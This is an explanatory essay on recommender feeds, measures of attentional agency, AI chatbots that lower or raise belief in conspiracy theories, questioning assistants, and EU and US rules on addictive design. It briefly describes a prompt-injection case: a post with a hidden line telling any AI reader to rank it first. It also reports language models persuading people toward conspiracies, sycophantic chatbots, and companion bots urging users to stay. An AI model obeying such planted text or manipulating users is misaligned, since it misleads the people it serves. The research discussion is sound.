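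Many people like personalisation when given the choice. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a trial of a recommender that users could adjust, including by switching on more varied suggestions. Users clicked on 65 per cent of the standard recommendations and 62 per cent of the varied ones, but they valued having the option. People who join such a trial are probably keener on settings than most, but the result is still a reason to offer Ruth more variety without forcing it on Martin.

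### Choosing who does the ranking

Ruth could also keep using the platform but replace its ranking. Under a proposal called middleware, outside providers would rank a platform's posts, and each user would choose a provider. A newspaper or a medical charity, for example, might offer its own ranking.

Lazar and colleagues report that middleware has largely stalled, although Bluesky offers custom feeds. Ranking models need records of what people watched and clicked, which platforms refuse to share, citing competition and data-protection law. The legal reason has some merit, because Ruth can agree to hand over her own history, but a middleware provider would also want to learn from the behaviour of people who never chose its service.

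Lazar and colleagues propose an alternative recommender built on a language model. Because it can read the posts, it would rely much less on records of other people's clicks. It would keep a record of what Ruth has already seen and a written description of what she wants, which she could inspect and correct. She might write that she wants her sister's news first and nothing about gluten after nine in the evening. The recommender would gather posts from several sites and choose among them by reasoning about her description.

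Some of this is still difficult. The recommender has to find good candidates without a platform's central database, keep its running costs low enough, and interpret preferences that people express badly. It also has to resist hidden instructions. For example, a company selling wheat-free bread could hide a line in a post telling any AI that reads it to rank the post first.

And choosing a provider won't necessarily make Ruth's beliefs easier to correct. Two years ago she would probably have picked a ranking from a gluten-free magazine.

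### Measuring control over attention

In *Push and Pull*, Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024) propose a way to measure how much control a platform gives people. They define attentional agency as people's ability to allocate their attention according to their own desires, goals and intentions. Their measure also covers advocates, the people or companies who want to influence what someone else sees.

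pull = value the feed gives the user ÷ the most the platform could give the user

push = value the feed gives the advocate ÷ the most the platform could give the advocate

In both formulas, "the most" depends on the platform's technology and its information about the user. Posts lower down count for less because people give them less attention.

Suppose a feed has two positions, and an item counts half as much in the second as in the first. The photographs of the new kitchen are worth 10 to Ruth and nothing to the bread company. The company's advertisement is worth 2 to Ruth and 8 to the company.

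| Order | Value to Ruth | Value to the company | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs first | 10 + 1 = 11 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Advertisement first | 2 + 5 = 7 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 0.64 | 1 |

Putting the advertisement first reduces Ruth's pull by about a third and doubles the company's push. If she had wanted the bread as much as the company wanted to sell it, a single ranking could have maximized both. Platforms already estimate values like these when they rank posts, so an auditor with access could check, for example, whether teenagers get less pull than adults.

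The weakness is that platforms infer the values from behaviour, so the feed that kept Ruth up for forty minutes could receive a perfect score. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this and mention addiction as a case where attention and well-being diverge. The measure is also lenient on platforms with little information, because it compares each one only with the best it could do given what it knows. An auditor could improve the measure by taking the values from what Ruth has written in her profile. Pull would then measure how closely the feed follows her instructions.

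### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Correcting the feed removes a pressure on Ruth's belief, but she may still hold it. Psychologists had long thought conspiracy theories were especially hard to change people's minds about because they meet psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that the counter-evidence had been too weak and too general.

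Researchers recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where two of the researchers worked, participants described the theory in their own words and gave the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised each participant's belief, then argued against it, adapting its case to that person.

Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to the Science Media Centre, fact-checkers examined a sample of the chatbot's arguments and found 99 per cent of them true.

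People usually still hold some belief after a fall of that size. Someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would end at 64, still leaning towards the theory. But the result suggests that many of these people could have responded to evidence all along, but nobody had addressed their particular reasons. A leaflet saying that gluten is harmless wouldn't do much to change Ruth's mind. She would pay more attention to somebody who asked why her headaches eased when she gave up bread, and then explained that headaches often come and go by themselves.

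Later studies support the finding. One experiment with nearly 1,000 people, summarised in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a person, so the content seems to matter more than the perceived source. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the result to very old prejudices. Rand, Pennycook and Costello, in *Human-AI dialogue research*, also list a study of theories about unfolding events. Most of this work comes from the original team or their collaborators, so replications by unconnected researchers would strengthen the evidence a good deal.

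*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested whether the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Models told to argue for the theories raised people's belief in them, and on average arguing against the theories had no inherent advantage over arguing for them.

Truth still had some advantages. People were more likely to change their minds by a very large amount when the model argued against a theory than when it argued for one, and the researchers could reverse the effect of the misleading conversations. Debunking a theory also had about three times as much effect as promoting it on what people were willing to post on social media. One model refused most requests to mislead, so companies can limit this kind of misuse.

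### Assistants that question instead of concluding

The debunking chatbot's conclusion was fixed before the conversation began. Koralus wants AI assistants to behave more like good philosophy tutors, who make sure students have faced the main questions about a subject but don't try to win them over.

Koralus uses a standard example from philosophy courses to show how a question can change someone's mind. A student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. The tutor asks whether a person who looks at a broken watch that happens to show the right time knows what time it is. Most students decide that the person doesn't, and so give up their definition. The tutor prompted the new judgment, but it is still the students' own because they reached it by their own reasoning.

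On this account, people should aim for judgments that would survive an appropriate range of further questions. Koralus calls this state erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. It doesn't require asking every possible question, which would prevent people from making even simple decisions, such as what to have for dinner. The assistant's task is to pick the few questions most likely to matter.

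The assistant might ask Ruth what else changed when she gave up bread, and how many people stopped eating wheat, kept their headaches and never made a video about it. It would have succeeded even if she answered both questions and still blamed gluten.

Koralus accepts that questions can manipulate people too. A food app that asks "Have you seen what's most popular today?" plays on the fear of missing out, which few people would consider a good reason to choose a meal. Koralus therefore requires the assistant to aim at the truth, protect users' privacy, stay under their control, and draw its questions from communities of inquirers that users choose to join. That last requirement brings back an old problem, because Ruth might join a community of gluten avoiders whose list leaves out questions that challenge their beliefs.

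The proposal is a philosophical argument, and the paper reports no trial of it. Koralus cites the conspiracy experiment as an early sign that such assistants are feasible. But the researchers had told that chatbot to "very effectively persuade" people, so it is an example of what Koralus calls rhetoric. The experiment shows that an AI can change minds with true statements, but it did not test whether an assistant that only asked questions would change any.

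*Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026) reviews the design of 134 interactive systems from the past thirty years and asks what each would lack if its purpose were to help people reflect. Persuasive technology and systems for working with AI scored lowest. Persuasive technology starts with a target, such as walking more or spending less, and moves people towards it. Reflection is useful to such a system only if it helps people reach the target, and it gets in the way if it leads them to reject the target.

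Akhtar found that only 12 of the systems helped people go beyond describing their experience, and that in 51 the system set the pace. Systems that let people set their own pace scored much higher overall. The scores come from published descriptions of hand-picked examples, so they measure how well a design fits Akhtar's ideal, not whether its users thought more carefully. Adding a prompt to reflect may achieve little, since the encouraging message in the one sec experiment didn't seem to help.

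The complaint about targets is a good one, but it doesn't apply to every target. A person who has decided to quit smoking wants an app that treats the decision as settled. Ruth is still making up her mind about gluten, so an app designed to get her eating bread again would settle the question for her.

### Who decides which beliefs to loosen

A tool that can weaken false beliefs can also weaken true ones. If gluten does give Ruth headaches, a chatbot instructed to lower her confidence in that belief would argue her out of a fact. Somebody also has to choose which beliefs to target. Even conspiracy theories aren't a safe choice, because some conspiracies are real, as Watergate was. A company that makes this choice has a great deal of power over its users, even if it means well.

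Its defenders could say that influence is unavoidable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues this about nudges, because people always choose in some setting that affects them. Koralus replies that one might as well call uncharted rainforest a garden. His reply is fair for customs that nobody planned, but a feed is much more like a garden because a company chose its weights, so leaving Ruth's feed alone isn't neutral. It doesn't follow that the company may also select her beliefs for treatment.

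One safeguard is for the assistant to wait until Ruth names a belief she wants to examine, so that nobody else picks it for her. This would miss many of the people who hold mistaken beliefs most firmly, because they seldom ask for help, and many would choose a sycophantic chatbot if they did. Someone can also ask to discuss a belief without agreeing to the direction of the argument. Participants in the conspiracy experiment chose which theory to discuss, but the researchers had already chosen the direction.

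When a system shows its reasons, people can check what it tells them. In *Self++*, a framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, Piumsomboon (2026) asks systems to reveal their aims and uncertainty, and to let users contest or override them. Ruth could look up a study the assistant cited and discover that it doesn't exist, but she would find it much harder to notice a study the assistant had left out. Piumsomboon concedes that deciding what to reveal is a value judgment. An assistant can reduce this problem, though not remove it, by giving the best case against its own suggestion.

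Symmetry would mean treating opposing views alike. A tester could tell the assistant in one conversation that gluten causes headaches and in another that it doesn't, and check that it asks equally hard questions both times. But the assistant shouldn't present the two sides as equally strong regardless of the evidence. Suppose Ruth's odds are 4 to 1 that gluten is to blame, and a dietitian's report should cut them to 1 to 1. If the assistant then presents a video from her feed as equally strong evidence for the other side, her odds go back to 4 to 1, cancelling the effect of the report. The video should hardly have moved her odds, because it was picked from her viewing history.

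Making it easy to leave a conversation limits the damage when the other safeguards fail. Ruth should be able to end the conversation without being urged to stay, and to delete what the assistant has recorded about her. But what she came to believe during the conversation may stay with her after she leaves. The fall in conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months, which is welcome if the theories were false, but it also suggests that a chatbot's misleading arguments could have lasting effects. A written record of the reasons that changed her mind would let Ruth return to her old view if one of them turned out to be wrong.

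Of the four, I expect asking first to matter most for consent and symmetry to matter most for accuracy. They work best on a narrow task.

Ruth's six-week comparison is such a task. An assistant could keep the diary, ask about the soy sauce before she starts and count the headaches at the end, without taking a position on wheat. Six weeks is short enough that chance could still mislead her, but she would be judging the result by her own standard.

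If the counts came out equal and she gave up the belief, she could take gluten off her list of interests so that the feed would stop showing her posts supporting the belief. She would still have to explain her change of mind to her followers. None of these tools would help much with that, though the app could at least stop showing her old posts to new followers.

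## Laws on addictive design: off switches, safer defaults and liability

Ruth can't hide her old posts from new followers or choose a feed that ends unless the company behind the app lets her. Lawmakers and courts have begun to decide when companies must offer such choices. By early December 2026, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws and enforces some of them, had proposed two laws on addictive design and was using an existing law against TikTok and Meta. In the United States, a Los Angeles court had held Meta and Google liable for harm to a young user, and a federal judge had refused to block a California law on children's feeds.

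| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it mainly protects | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act | EU proposal | Consumers of all ages | Let people switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use |
| KIDS Act | EU proposal | Minors | Among other things, avoid chatbot designs likely to make children emotionally dependent |
| Digital Services Act | EU law in force | Users of very large platforms | Assess and reduce the risks that a service creates |
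| SB 976 | California law that a judge declined to block | Minors | Get a parent's consent before showing a personalised feed |

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which create legal duties. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on both proposals and may change them substantially.

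### An off switch for adults

The European Commission published the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The act's explanatory memorandum describes that directive as the product of a market that came before the attention economy.

Article 17 covers addictive features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI among them. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), this duty applies both to features designed to encourage compulsive use and to those that a company could reasonably have foreseen would do so. Because the duty includes foreseeable effects, regulators would not have to prove what designers intended.

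张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese newspaper report on a draft of the proposal, adds two more examples. The first is notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. A good switch for these would turn off alerts about popular videos but keep alerts from Ruth's sister. The second is AI that simulates a personal relationship to keep people talking. That seems to describe a companion chatbot that answers a goodbye with "I need you!" It fits less well with a chatbot that hints at one more thing to say, because a chatbot can make someone curious without pretending to be their friend. Yet in the experiment on farewells, such hints kept people talking longest.

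Consumer law usually concerns purchases, and Ruth bought nothing during her forty minutes. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would count continued use of a service as a "transactional decision". A company could then break consumer law by unfairly influencing her decision to keep watching.

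The proposal is stricter about deception. Article 10 would ban interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, and an annex would ban ten practices in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. This roughly follows the distinction that Monge Roffarello and colleagues drew between deceptive and seductive patterns. Companies could still use seductive patterns on anyone who hadn't switched them off.

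Enforcement could become stricter. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, which is an important reason to replace a directive with a regulation. The Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. Companies would have 12 months after the law entered into force to redesign their interfaces. The Commission could also update Article 17 without repeating the full legislative process, which would help if companies replaced autoplay with a new way to hold users' attention.

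### Why the features would stay on by default

The Commission considered making companies turn these features off for everyone unless a user chose otherwise. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected this option in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to have to opt in to such features. This figure leaves out respondents who opposed any action, and people who answer consultations tend to have strong views, so it doesn't represent the share of all Europeans who want an opt-in.

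European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, had asked for the stronger rule. In *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), it proposed that features encouraging people to spend more time or money be off until the user explicitly chooses them, with one clearly visible way to turn them off again. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, argues that an off switch leaves people to protect themselves against designs that companies have tested and profit from.

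Suppose that 60 out of 100 users would like autoplay and 40 would rather not have it.

| Rule | Who changes the setting | Users left with the wrong setting |
|---|---|---|
| On by default, with an off switch | 1 in 10 of those who don't want autoplay | 36 |
| Off by default, with no prompt | 1 in 10 of those who want it | 54 |
| Off by default, and the company offers it once | 7 in 10 of those who want it | 18 |

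If people leave settings alone, the stricter rule looks worse, because more of them wanted autoplay than didn't. The Commission's concern for consumers' experience therefore has some merit. But a company would probably tell people about autoplay, since it keeps them watching, and it has almost no reason to advertise the switch that stops it. Martin's mistake would also be easier to correct than Ruth's, because he would soon notice that autoplay was missing, while she would have to remember the switch just as the next video was starting.

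The worry about business models is less persuasive, because if Ruth would have turned autoplay off when asked, the revenue the company loses comes from viewing she didn't want. 张 reports that the impact assessment estimates the benefits of the whole proposal at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time saved, and the continuing compliance costs at €678 million a year. Those totals also cover things like subscriptions and pricing, so they don't show what the off switch alone is worth or how much more a safer default would achieve.

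A default can also go wrong if companies make the controls annoying or confusing. Domínguez de Olazábal compares off switches with cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people came to blame privacy law for them. She expects confusing controls for addictive features to have the same effect. Turning the features off by default wouldn't remove this danger, since an app could ask Ruth every evening whether she wanted autoplay back. The proposed ban on repeatedly trying to reverse people's decisions would help, and so might Article 29, which according to Sibony and colleagues would prohibit interface designs that undermine compliance.

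A deeper objection is that an off switch gives a tired person one more decision to make. In a 2026 policy brief from the DSA Observatory, a research project on the Digital Services Act, Albert, Sax and Helberger argue that addictive designs wear people down and steer their goals over time, so rules aimed at individual decisions can't be enough. Their argument is convincing for endless feeds, where the harm builds up through hundreds of small choices, but less so for a setting that Ruth only has to change once.

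The off switch could weaken existing protection. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the 2005 directive, properly interpreted, already prohibits interfaces that use people's data and behavioural weaknesses to keep them online. If so, a company might cite its new off switch as a defence against these older and broader rules, which the proposal carries over. Domínguez de Olazábal wants lawmakers to rule this out, which they could probably do with one sentence in the final text.

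### Stricter rules for children

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It covers social networks, chatbots, games and app stores, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the Commission's plans include keeping children under 13 off social media and making companies offer older children a safe version.

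For chatbots, the difference from the Digital Fairness Act is that adults would get a switch for AI that simulates a relationship, while for minors, companies would have to avoid building the feature if it is "likely to create emotional dependencies". *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that this duty would apply to general chatbots as well as companion apps, as long as minors could use them.

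Roeingh also asks how a company can test for a harm that may appear only after months of conversation. The company could follow consenting users for several weeks and check whether they turned away from friends and family, as researchers have done with sycophantic chatbots. But it would be hard to justify recruiting lonely 14-year-olds to find out whether a product makes them dependent, so companies would have to rely partly on evidence from adults and on close monitoring after release.

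The EU already favours safer defaults for minors. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a law firm's guide, summarises guidance that platforms should disable streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default for children, and give children's explicit signals priority over behavioural ones. If Ruth were 15, a platform following this guidance would give more weight to her tap on "Not interested" than to the seconds she spent on a video. The same measures could also work for adults, and the experiments on unwanted use described earlier were mostly about adults.

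Some countries have focused on users' age instead of design. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts (张). France's parliament passed a ban for under-15s in July 2026, but the Constitutional Council blocked it over free expression, privacy and the way ages would be checked. An age limit may protect children for a few years, but they get the same endless feed once they are old enough to have an account.

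### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires very large platforms to look for and reduce systemic risks in their services, including risks to health. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) treats addictive design as one of these risks. The Commission has to show that a particular company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, because the Act doesn't list forbidden features.

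In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had done so. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. AK Europa's *Digital Fairness Act*, a commentary from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, notes that the Commission provisionally judged TikTok's countermeasures insufficient, partly because users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. The Commission suggested that TikTok disable endless scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok rejected the findings as false and said it would challenge them.

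These remedies go much further than an off switch, because they would change the app for people who never open its settings. In July, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta too. Preliminary findings set out the Commission's accusations and its reasons for them, and the company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

On 6 November, the European Commission issued a second set of preliminary findings against TikTok, this time about rabbit holes. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. It faults TikTok's assessment of the risk and its efforts to reduce it.

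This case concerns more than time. Suppose a teenager watches TikTok for only twenty minutes a day and stops when she means to. One day she lingers on a sad video because a friend is ill, and by the weekend her feed is full of sad videos. She could still be harmed, and a time limit wouldn't fix this. TikTok would have to respond to her lingering differently, for example by treating it as weaker evidence of what she wants when the subject is distressing, or by mixing in other videos before sad ones fill the feed.

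TikTok could reply that she can press "Not interested", but few people use such controls, and a sad teenager may not think of it.

### What American courts have decided

In the United States, people have sued over the same designs. 张 reports that a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. brought a case in Los Angeles, saying that the designs of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had hooked her from childhood. According to testimony, she spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager. She said that beauty filters and recommended posts had fed her worries about her appearance, and that she developed body dysmorphic disorder and severe depression. Her lawyers produced an internal Meta document from 2015 about using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep them on its services. In March 2026, the court held Meta and Google liable and awarded $6 million.

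Her claim was about how the companies had built their products. This matters because a federal law, Section 230, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Someone who sues over a harmful video will usually lose, but a plaintiff suing over autoplay can argue that the company made the feature itself. It is less clear whether Section 230 protects recommendations, because they combine a company's ranking with other people's posts.

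Six million dollars is very little for either company, and a verdict in one trial doesn't bind other courts. Designers also can't learn from the verdict which features to change, because K.G.M. encountered the filters, the recommendations and the rest of each app together. The larger effect may come from the number of similar cases. Clay Calvert, a media law specialist at the American Enterprise Institute quoted in the same report, expects that a series of such verdicts would force companies to rethink their designs. A company expecting such verdicts might remove its riskiest features, or just add warnings and age checks that look good in court.

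California has instead set rules in advance through SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act. It bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent gives verifiable consent. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, reports that the law also switches personalisation off by default for minors and limits their default feed to an hour a day. From 2027, companies will have to assess which users are minors.

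Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to suspend the main provisions during their legal challenge. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about moderating content as protected expression. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused because he thought the companies were unlikely to win.

Davila accepted that moderation can express a view, since a platform that removes posts about self-harm is making a value judgment. But he saw a personalised feed as "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He reasoned that a platform recommends cat videos because a model predicts that somebody will watch them, not because its directors like cats.

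The cat example is a good one, but the mirror comparison leaves out the weights that the company chooses. Twitter's decision to count a reply far more than a like didn't reflect anybody's interests. The companies could argue that choosing weights is an editorial judgment. Davila's best answer would be that a weight chosen to keep people scrolling doesn't communicate anything, even if somebody had to choose it.

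Under his distinction, a platform that ranked posts by civility, or by their appeal to both sides in politics, might have a stronger claim to free speech than one that ranked by clicks, because it would be promoting values of its own. A legislature might then find it easier to restrict engagement ranking than to require any particular replacement. The companies can still contest the law, since Davila decided only whether to block it while the case proceeds.

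### The dispute over "addictive"

In a statement by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank (ITIF, 2026), Patrick Grady argues that the EU has made up the category of addictive design. Grady's reasons are that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows the design features at issue cause it. Grady adds that if the test is "compulsive" or "excessive" use, books and television might also count as addictive.

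TikTok has made a milder version of this case. *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, a summary of its response to the Commission's consultation, says the company prefers the term "persuasive design", considers the science of digital addiction unsettled and regards screen time as a poor measure of harm. TikTok also wants the largest platforms exempted from any new duty that overlaps with the Digital Services Act.

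The critics are right about the word "addictive", but a design can keep Ruth up without giving her a disorder, and the trials of autoplay and time limits show that changing a feature can change how long people stay. The law would be easier to defend if it dropped the word and instead covered features that people would choose in advance to do without, which is close to the test that Allcott and colleagues suggest. A regulator could run that test by offering a random sample of users a plain choice between keeping a feature and giving it up, with neither option preselected. This test would presumably exclude novels, since most people would choose to keep them.

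Uncertainty about the science is also a reason to prefer an off switch to a ban. An official would find it hard to judge whether Martin's three hours of videos are "excessive", but a switch lets Martin decide for himself. The Commission's compromise looks better on this argument than on EDRi's, though a safer default would also leave the decision to him.

Mbioh (2025) argues in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act* that EU regulators treat users as if they simply respond to stimuli, so they blame autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications and neglect the personal and social reasons why people use apps compulsively. Removing autoplay, for example, doesn't relieve a user's loneliness. Mbioh doesn't oppose design rules, but wants governments to combine them with measures that deal with the causes earlier.

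### Time, children and beliefs

Almost all these measures address how long people stay, what they spend or how they feel, and hardly any address whether people can change their minds. If Ruth used the proposed switch to turn off autoplay, the gluten video wouldn't play until she tapped it, but it would still come first. A chatbot that didn't simulate friendship could still agree with her theory every day. The November findings come closest because they address the loop that fills her feed, but the Commission is concerned with sadness and body image, and Ruth's videos are mostly cheerful.

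Some rules might help Ruth by accident. SB 976 would interrupt the loop for a teenager in California, because her default feed couldn't use what she had watched. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender that isn't based on profiling. Ruth could switch to it now if she knew it existed, but she might still see plenty about gluten from the accounts she follows.

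Lawmakers have good reason to be careful. A government with the power to decide which beliefs a feed should weaken could do more damage than the feed, and that power would almost immediately conflict with free expression law. But a law could protect people's ability to correct their feeds without choosing their beliefs. For example, it could require platforms to honor "Not interested" until the user withdraws it, or to put labels like Instagram's on every recommended post.
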